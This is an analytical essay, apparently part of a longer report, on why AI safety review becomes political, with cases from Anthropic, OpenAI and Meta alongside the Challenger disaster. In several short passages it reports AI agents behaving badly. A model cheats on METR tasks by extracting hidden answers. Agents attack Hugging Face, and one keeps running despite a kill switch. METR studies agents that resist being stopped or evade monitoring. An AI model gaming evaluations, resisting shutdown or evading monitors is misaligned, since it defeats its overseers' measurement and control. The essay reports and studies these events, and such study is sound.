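Karnofsky gives a rare inside account of the staff time and attention a safety framework takes, though he gives no total for hours or money. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, advised the company on carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, and led its rewrite. He was defending a change he had pushed for, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but he had seen which jobs the policy created and who had to do them.

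In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the relevant risk was low. One aim was to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, which are filters that block such requests and answers. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap, and adjust those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, and decided whom to exempt. Companies that sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms also had to run the filters.

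Much of the work at Anthropic needed help from busy people with other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with staff from many departments to coordinate it. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like its Responsible Scaling Policy, but he was unsure whether it was worth the effort.

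The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, which he thought was good, and to limit how much data could leave its network, which he thought was a reasonable bet. But he worried that focusing on theft of the model weights had taken attention away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky was more positive about the report in which Anthropic explained to its board and the public why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. To write it, staff had to gather information from across the company, and they learned where the protections were weakest. The report also affected later decisions, because when somebody proposed changing the filters or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

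Karnofsky thought the preparation for the next level, ASL-4, was largely misdirected. Staff generally understood the policy to require protecting the model weights against hackers working for governments. He saw no plausible way to do this in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try long shots or keep making gradual improvements. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed the threshold, because finding that they had could badly damage the company. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

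Karnofsky judged a measure by how much it reduces risk relative to the damage it does to the business. That is a sensible test for choosing between two filters, but it is harder to apply to a requirement to stop, which is meant to do serious damage to the business when a company can't show that it is safe. Karnofsky mostly thought a pause by one company would achieve little, and anyone who agrees will count nearly all of that damage as waste. People who think the company should not build such a model without the protections will see the pressure as a sign that the rule was constraining the company.

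### Pressure to test faster

At OpenAI, the best-known complaint has been that testing was too short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it spent evaluating new models from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) relays the accounts of eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while people evaluating the newer o3 model had only days. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

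Critics also objected to how OpenAI tested its models. The company had promised to give models further training to test whether they could help with biological weapons, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Some tests used a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said the time saved came from automation and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It pointed out that no common standard required the extra training tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. A spokesperson answered Obsolete's questions about the story by referring it to the newly updated *Preparedness Framework*.

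The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too stark, because the six months seem to cover all the testing of GPT-4, while the few days are how long particular testers had. But short access did limit what some testers could find out. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple software around the model, and that more effort could probably produce higher scores.

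Later figures don't show a steady decline. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025, but had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol's protections and strengthening them. It then gave the model to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing. OpenAI called the work before general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Neither phrase is precise enough to compare with GPT-4's six months, and "extensive" can refer to more computers as well as more days. Later in 2026 OpenAI went further and paused some of its training.

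### Ways to shorten the wait

Companies usually try to shorten a long queue by sorting projects by risk and letting the safest ones skip the full review. How much this helps depends on which cases leave the queue. The team that receives 9.5 cases a month, for example, needs two months for each. If it stops reviewing 1.5 cases a month of average difficulty, the average time falls to two weeks. But a company will usually exempt the easiest cases first. If those took only half a day each, the remaining eight would average about three and a half days of work, and each would still spend about 46 days in the queue.

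A company can also approve a category of cases in advance. In the imagined launch, the reviewers could agree once on which customers may use the hacking tools, what identity checks they must pass and which monitors must be running. A sales manager could then admit any new customer who met those conditions, without another review. The approval should lapse when the model changes, because a better model could make the same tools much more dangerous. Product teams may also word their descriptions of new projects to fit an approved category.

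Earlier evidence can save more time when a new model differs little from one that testers already understand. Before reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had concluded that further small steps from GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. So it checked whether anything important had changed in the new model's design, its training incentives or what it could access. METR also estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the existing trend. It judged the model a low-risk improvement. Because small steps can add up, reviewers need to compare each model with the last one they studied fully, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

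Reviewers can have some of the evidence ready before anyone sets a launch date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically, whether or not a release was due. A reviewer who already has a recent assessment has less to do at launch, but such an assessment quickly goes out of date. METR examined how well a group of AI agents could keep running without permission if the company tried to stop them, and expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

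Meta has gone furthest towards replacing human reviewers, at least for changes to its apps. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on internal documents about the company's privacy and integrity reviews, which cover harms such as exposing users' data, endangering children and spreading falsehoods. People had previously done almost all of these reviews, and an update couldn't reach billions of users without their approval, but Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

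Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

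Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. But the documents that Allyn and Bond saw seem to conflict with the claim that only low-risk decisions were being automated, since they show that Meta was considering automating reviews involving AI safety, risks to young people and violent content.

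Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking and missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could remove duplicated work if people checked the system. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, argued that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

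The questionnaire is probably the weakest point. If the product team hasn't noticed that a feature could help someone stalk a former partner, its answers won't mention that risk. A human reviewer might ask about it, although an AI system may apply a rule more consistently than a tired human. Meta's audits could catch the omission if the auditors look at the features as well as whether the system handled the answers correctly.

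In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Most of the people affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that moving away from individual manual reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the cuts and that the memo said technology could now handle many routine decisions. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* adds that Meta appeared to be merging several privacy and regulatory teams into one.

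Outsiders can't test Protti's claim without the audit results, and a process can reliably meet every written requirement while missing harms that nobody wrote down. Automation also may not shorten the wait for difficult projects, because if a company cuts its reviewers as fast as it cuts their workload, the remaining reviewers will be just as busy.

### When delay buys information

Waiting is useful when someone uses the time to learn something that could change the decision. In the imagined launch, the first twenty attempts left a range of about 1% to 32% for the model's true success rate. Suppose the researchers use their ten days to run a hundred attempts on a repaired server, and the model succeeds in ten. The range would narrow to about 5% to 18%. But if the company would limit the hacking tools to vetted customers anywhere in that range, it has no reason to hold the restricted launch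 for the result, and anyone who still insists on waiting may have other reasons. The company could run the test after the launch and use the result to decide whether to loosen the limits.

Time in a queue usually reveals nothing about a model because no one is reviewing it, although employees using the model in the meantime may find a problem. Time spent testing can reveal more. TechBriefly reports that some of GPT-4's concerning abilities came to light only after two months of testing. This is a good reason to be wary of a schedule that allows only a few days, even if every planned test fits. But it is only one case, so it doesn't establish how long the minimum should be.

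Extra time may also be no help when the method is the problem. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that would take a human about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Running the same tasks for another month would have produced more cheating without settling how to count it. METR also said that checking whether future models had learned to evade monitoring would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which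 a longer test before release wouldn't provide by itself.

A company can sometimes add protections and release a model before a slow test is finished. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it had not established that its model was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after extensive work, including a large randomised trial. The protections were in place throughout, so customers could use the model while the research continued.

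That solution works only if the company can tighten or withdraw access later. If the imagined company planned to publish its model's weights, anyone could keep a copy, and a bad result ten days after the launch would come too late. The company should then finish the test first, even if customers already know the launch date.

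## Why does safety review become political?

Safety review becomes political when groups with different interests compete to influence a decision that none of them can make alone. The product and safety teams can agree on every measurement and still want different decisions, because each would bear the consequences of a different mistake. When customers already know the launch date, for example, a slow test causes more trouble for the product team than for the safety team.

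### One risk, several thresholds

Suppose a delay would cost a company $20 million in lost sales and would halve the probability *p* of a failure costing $500 million. On average, the delay saves half of *p* × $500 million, which is *p* × $250 million. It is worth its cost when

*p* × $250 million > $20 million, so *p* > 0.08, or 8%.

A delay would cost the product unit the whole $20 million in sales, but perhaps only a tenth of the damage from a failure would come out of its budget, with the rest of the company absorbing the remainder. The delay therefore saves the unit only *p* × $25 million, so it will want to wait only when *p* exceeds 80%.

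If everyone agrees that *p* is 20%, waiting leaves the company $30 million better off on average and the unit $15 million worse off. A better test won't end the argument unless it moves the estimate below 8% or above 80%.

Safety staff can have distorted incentives too. Suppose a safety team bears only a twentieth of the cost of delay, or $1 million, but expects to take the full blame for a failure. It will want to wait whenever *p* exceeds 0.4%. If *p* is 5%, waiting would cost the company an average of $7.5 million more than it saved, but the safety team would still ask for it.

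If most of the harm from a failure falls on outsiders, the company as a whole is in the same position as its product unit. If a failure would cost the public another $4.5 billion, waiting would be worthwhile for the company and the public combined once *p* exceeded 0.8%. An executive who balanced every department's interests perfectly would still take more risk than is good for the public.

These sums assume each group cares only about average losses in money. If a single $500 million failure could bankrupt a company, it has good reason to wait at a lower probability of failure than these sums suggest, and money is a poor measure of deaths.

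### What people compete to control

People rarely say openly that they would accept a dangerous launch to meet a deadline. They are more likely to argue about procedure, where a small change can decide the outcome.

The burden of proof is probably the most powerful of these procedural choices. In the imagined launch, the model broke into the practice network in two of twenty attempts. Suppose the company considers a true success rate above 5% dangerous. If the safety staff must prove that the rate is above 5%, they will fail, because a model with a rate of exactly 5% would succeed at least twice in about 26% of such tests. If the product managers must prove that the rate is below 5%, they will also fail, because the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts. With this test result, the side that has to prove its case loses. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI had acted on suspicion about hacking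 but wanted positive evidence of autonomy before it added a safeguard.

Someone also has to define the threshold. If the company chose 5% before the test, nobody can accuse it of fitting the number to the result. If it chooses afterwards, the product managers will find good reasons to set it at 15%, and the safety staff to set it at 1%. Vague wording also invites dispute. If the threshold refers to "reliable" break-ins, someone can argue that two successes in twenty don't count.

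The people who choose the tests can influence the result without falsifying anything. If a model breaks in on 10% of its attempts, a batch of twenty attempts has about a 12% chance of containing no break-ins. A manager who can order five batches has a 48% chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the executives. A safety researcher could likewise keep testing until a batch looked alarming. Reporting every batch would prevent both tricks, as long as somebody outside the two teams can see the raw results.

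Teams therefore have reason to fight over who can see those results. A reviewer who reads the full logs might discover that the model nearly broke in on six other attempts, which a table of successes and failures would not show. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict logs that contain trade secrets or customers' data, but the same restriction can protect a weak argument from criticism.

The launch date determines how much evidence the safety team can gather. Once the company has announced a date, a safety team that needs more time has to ask for a delay, and everyone can see what the company would lose by waiting. If there were no fixed date, the product team would have to wait for the test result.

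The chief executive will probably read a one-page summary of all this. Whoever writes it could truthfully say "The model broke into a practice network" or "The model failed in 90% of attempts, and one of its two successes depended on a configuration error." The writer also decides whether to mention that the researchers disagreed.

Budgets affect who can produce evidence. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports his complaint that the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike also said safety had lost out to "shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating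 the members more deeply across its research.

### What interviews with staff found

Interviews with employees whose job is to raise concerns show that many have little control over these choices. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. The practitioners said that companies usually acted in response to bad publicity or another outside shock. Staff often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and their employers judged them by measures such as revenue that did not reflect the harm they prevented. The interviewees wanted companies to consider possible harms from the start of a project and to make particular people accountable for them.

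Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how this affects individuals. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they interviewed about two dozen technology workers, most of whom were trying to bring AI ethics into product development. They called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because these workers, like business founders, had to win support for something that was not yet secure in the organisation.

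Their interviewees faced three main obstacles. Launches took priority over ethics work. Companies rewarded what they could measure, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on, so someone who had spent a year winning over a product manager might have to start again with a new one.

Ali and colleagues concluded that raising an ethical problem carried great personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Without a formal review process, an objection looks like a personal choice to make trouble. A formal process can spread the risk because objecting is part of a reviewer's job.

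In *It's about Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers across five continents about their ethical concerns, surveying 115 people and interviewing 21. The concerns ranged from ordinary bugs to doubts about whether an entire industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Engineers are relatively powerful employees because companies compete for their skills, but many in the study could not resolve their concerns. Some couldn't afford to lose their income or had a visa that depended on their job. Widder and colleagues argued that engineers need collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as training to recognise them.

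In *Power and Play* (2024), a later study by Widder and different colleagues, three corporate teams and one activist team played a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. Whether people felt free to criticise depended on power within the group and on what they thought was within the "scope" of the discussion. A company can therefore silence an objection by treating it as a question for another meeting.

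The first three studies appeared before any company had piloted a safety framework, and they deal mostly with non-catastrophic harms. Their participants volunteered, so people with a grievance may be over-represented. The studies are good evidence of how pressure works but can't show how common it is at today's largest AI developers.

Employees of those developers have since tried collective action, which is harder to punish than one person's dissent. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a guess by one signatory, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of staff at such companies. In September, Altman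 and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both endorsed the idea of pacing development, though the letter was only one of several pressures on them.

### How warnings became normal before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence.

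Thiokol's managers then met privately. One told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that he and his colleagues had been under pressure to prove the launch was unsafe, when contractors normally had to prove it was safe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

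Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Engineers had first found damage to the seals years before the launch, although the design was not supposed to allow any. They analysed it, decided there was still a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flights returned safely, so when more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

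Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept as normal what it once considered a warning under its own standards. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. At NASA, people mostly followed the procedures, and the paperwork made each small step look reasonable. In Vaughan's account, schedule pressure mattered because it had shaped what people considered normal long before the eve of the launch.

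An AI company could drift in a similar way. The first time an agent tries to leave its sandbox, managers might hold an urgent meeting. After ten harmless attempts, they might just add the next one to a list of known issues, even if nobody has found out why the earlier ones were harmless.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Engineers could recover the shuttle's boosters after a flight, measure the damaged seals and compare them with seals of nearly the same design. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they can learn less about the next model from a harmless incident with the current one.

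Vaughan also described a group that had largely come to share a belief about what was safe. At AI companies, staff disagree publicly about whether the work is safe, and some of what looks like the normalisation of deviance may be an ordinary conflict in which one side has more authority. Deviance is also much easier to recognise after a disaster. A company that relaxes a rule after a year of harmless incidents might be drifting towards an accident, or it might have correctly learned that the rule was too strict.

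### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The most disputed recent case of dissent inside an AI company began with two disagreements at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. One was about future models that might write less of their reasoning in a form people can read. Such models could be more capable but harder to monitor.

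Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Wang was a co-author. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would end this kind of monitoring. Balesni said he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

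The other disagreement was about how much METR could see when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

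On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating a leak. Its security staff called in the researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with the suspected recipient of the leak to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

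Balesni said the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers denied ever sharing any outside OpenAI. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages as one reason for firing them. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

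Korbak also said that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking.

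Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it, and that the inbox was mixed with her own on her phone. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, but did not publicly explain what was.

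In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own researchers and outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI denied that it had fired them for raising concerns, and a research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also claimed that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

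Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development while working there. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. It is also normal for companies to protect model designs. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff employee-like access in the same period, it too excluded model architectures.

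Other evidence supports the researchers. They were central to work that exposed problems at OpenAI, and the company has never said publicly what information they mishandled. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI said at the time that those concerns had not led to his dismissal.

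Both accounts may be true. Somebody may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may have investigated outspoken people more closely than others. To find out, an outsider would need the written policy, the messages and a record of how the company treated other employees who did the same things, none of which is public.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations. Bullock reserved judgement on whether the firings were right. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand more transparency.

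Whichever account is true, employees who don't know which act led to the researchers losing their jobs may avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with auditors. The researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That claim is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but current employees who felt this way would have reason not to say so publicly. OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing the three cases by publishing the rules the researchers asked for, but it does not appear to have done so.

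The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR. So far it hasn't, and METR was among the four assessors that signed agreements in November. But the work is narrower than METR proposed. According to thezvi, METR asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, while its first agreed assessment covers misaligned behaviour in a single large training run.

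Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a Head Topics repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about a manager.

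Korbak said OpenAI was quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

### David Robinson leaves

Later that autumn David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He therefore had a good deal of influence over how OpenAI described its risks to the public, but he concluded that he couldn't change how the company handled them.

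In his Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge. The Indian Express quotes his view that "the time for trial and error is over". He blamed a culture of extreme confidence in which people assume they can solve problems as they arise. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which an emergency "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He also thought the company moved too fast for him to change its thinking from inside.

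Mint says he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted no one to build significantly more capable systems until researchers had developed the science needed to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and its improved monitoring during training.

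Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply can both be accurate. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in 2026, to its own disadvantage. But it announced several of those pauses after its agents had done something wrong, which is the pattern Robinson objected to. OpenAI's best counterexample is probably its August decision to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, because at that point it only suspected the model might be Critical for hacking.

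His comparison with nuclear power and aviation is useful, though the Challenger and Nimrod accidents show that engineers in mature industries can also persuade themselves to accept a danger. Experts from those fields would bring better methods to an AI company, but they would be under the same pressure to meet launch dates.

### Why open conflict can help

Politics can make safety review more thorough, because people who want a particular result are often the best at finding faults in the evidence against it. In the imagined launch, product managers have a strong motive to discover that one break-in went through a misconfigured server, while the safety staff want to know whether the other eighteen attempts failed because of faulty tools. Either group examining the test alone would probably find only the mistakes that hurt its own case.

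The argument over launching Challenger also exposed weak evidence. Thiokol's engineers presented flights on which the seals had suffered damage, including one at 75°F (24°C). NASA managers pointed out that the pattern didn't clearly implicate the cold, which was a fair criticism of the evidence shown. Later analysts added the flights without damage and found that all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F (18°C) had damaged seals in the relevant joints, compared with three of the nineteen warmer flights. With another day, the criticism could have led the engineers to this stronger argument, but the managers treated the gap in the engineers' case as a reason to launch.

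Conflict also reveals costs that one group doesn't bear. In the earlier calculation, the safety team would ask for a delay at a *p* of 0.5%, even though the delay would cost the company $20 million and save it an expected $1.25 million. The product team can point this out and perhaps suggest a cheaper restriction. Somebody also has to speak for the public, whose losses appear in neither team's budget.

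An argument improves a decision only if people on both sides can lose it without serious consequences for themselves. A product manager who loses will usually miss a sales target, but safety researchers who expect to lose their jobs if they are overruled may stop bringing awkward results to the meeting. An executive could then mistake their silence for agreement.

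## How do safety, product and legal teams reach a compromise?

Most disputes over a launch end in a settlement that leaves the disagreement unresolved. The product managers still think the safety staff are too cautious, and the safety staff still think the product managers are rushing, but the launch goes ahead on terms both can tolerate. Richard Cyert and James March called this pattern the "quasi-resolution of conflict" in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of groups with different goals and argued that it seldom settles which goal matters most.

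### How organisations live with conflict

One way to compromise is to find a decision that every team can accept, even if few think it is best. In the imagined launch, a full release would fail the safety staff's requirement, and a ten-day delay would fail the product managers'. Launching on time but limiting hacking help to vetted customers can meet both. This can also satisfy the security team and the lawyers if the company protects the weights better and mentions the late test in the system card, although the researchers would still prefer to fix the test first.

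A requirement counts in this method only if someone in the discussion insists on it. If nobody invites the security team, the model's weights may stay poorly protected and everyone present will still find the result acceptable. Hospitals that a criminal might attack take no part in the discussion.

A firm can also attend to its goals one after another. Cyert and March describe a company under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers. It does one and then the other, so it never has to compare them. In a launch review, the product managers might get their launch date in June and the researchers time to repair the test in July. But if another model is due in July, the researchers will probably have to wait again.

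The last method is to split a problem so that each department solves its own part. The safety staff build the filters, the security team protects the weights and the lawyers write the disclosures. Each can do good work and still miss a danger that involves more than one department. For example, the people who build the filters might assume that banned customers can't return, while account managers assume that the filters will stop any who do.

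Companies split their written rules in the same way. OpenAI keeps one framework for regulators and another for its release decisions, and Anthropic puts legal definitions of catastrophic risk in compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The split keeps statutory wording out of the safety policy and can also leave lawyers with fewer promises to defend. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a charge by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

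### Narrower access and staged release

The methods Cyert and March describe explain why launch disputes tend to end in one of a few familiar compromises. The published terms of three releases show what such compromises contain, but no source reports who argued for what inside the companies.

The simplest compromise is to limit a dangerous ability to vetted customers. The product team can still launch and serve its most valuable customers, the safety team can withhold the ability from people nobody has vetted, and the legal team can point to a vetting procedure. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for tiered access of this kind. It would vet potential partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their intended use was, to compensate for looser safeguards.

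OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. On 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and software developers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

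OpenAI could sell most of what Astra can do without waiting until its strongest hacking abilities were safe for everyone. But this arrangement depends on the refusals in the public version and the controls on the testers' accounts. OpenAI also announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak and to introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. Loosening these limits may be reasonable as defenders learn to use the tools and evidence accumulates, but it makes the launch terms a poor guide to the terms six months later.

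Restrictions on access usually loosen one customer at a time. Reviewers who approved fifty security firms might have refused five hundred, but sales managers ask them to add one firm at a time, and each looks much like the last one approved.

In a staged release, a company starts with a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The product managers get an early start and the safety staff get a chance to stop before most customers have the model. The danger is that people read too much into a quiet first stage. Suppose one customer in 5,000 would use the model for a serious attack, and the first stage has 500 customers. The chance that the group contains even one such customer is

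1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

The company should expect to see no attack during a small first stage whether or not its safeguards work, so the absence of one is little evidence that they do. It is even weaker evidence if the company chose its most trusted customers for that stage. A small first stage is much better for finding common problems, such as filters that block harmless work.

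### One model under two names

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) covers one model released as Fable, a public version with stronger safeguards, and Mythos, a restricted version. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

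A company that releases two versions of a model doesn't need one set of safeguards to suit both a hospital's security team and an anonymous teenager. Product managers can offer a capable model to the public and a less restricted one to specialists. Safety staff can keep strict filters on the public version without frequent complaints that they hinder legitimate security research. Lawyers can write different terms of use for each group.

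However, the two versions share the same underlying abilities, so the split depends on the public version's filters. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, may get much of what the company meant to restrict from the public version.

A company needs a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify interrupting the service. Anthropic announced on its website that Fable 5 would return globally on 1 July, which implies that at least some customers had lost access within weeks of its release. In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed a common framework for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An agreed score could spare a company from arguing about severity while customers wait, provided the company sets the scale before it knows how its own model scores.

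Commercial pressure can also make the two versions more alike. Customers of the public version will ask for fewer refusals, and customers of the restricted version will ask for easier sign-up. If the company grants both requests often enough, the versions will differ much less.

### Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold

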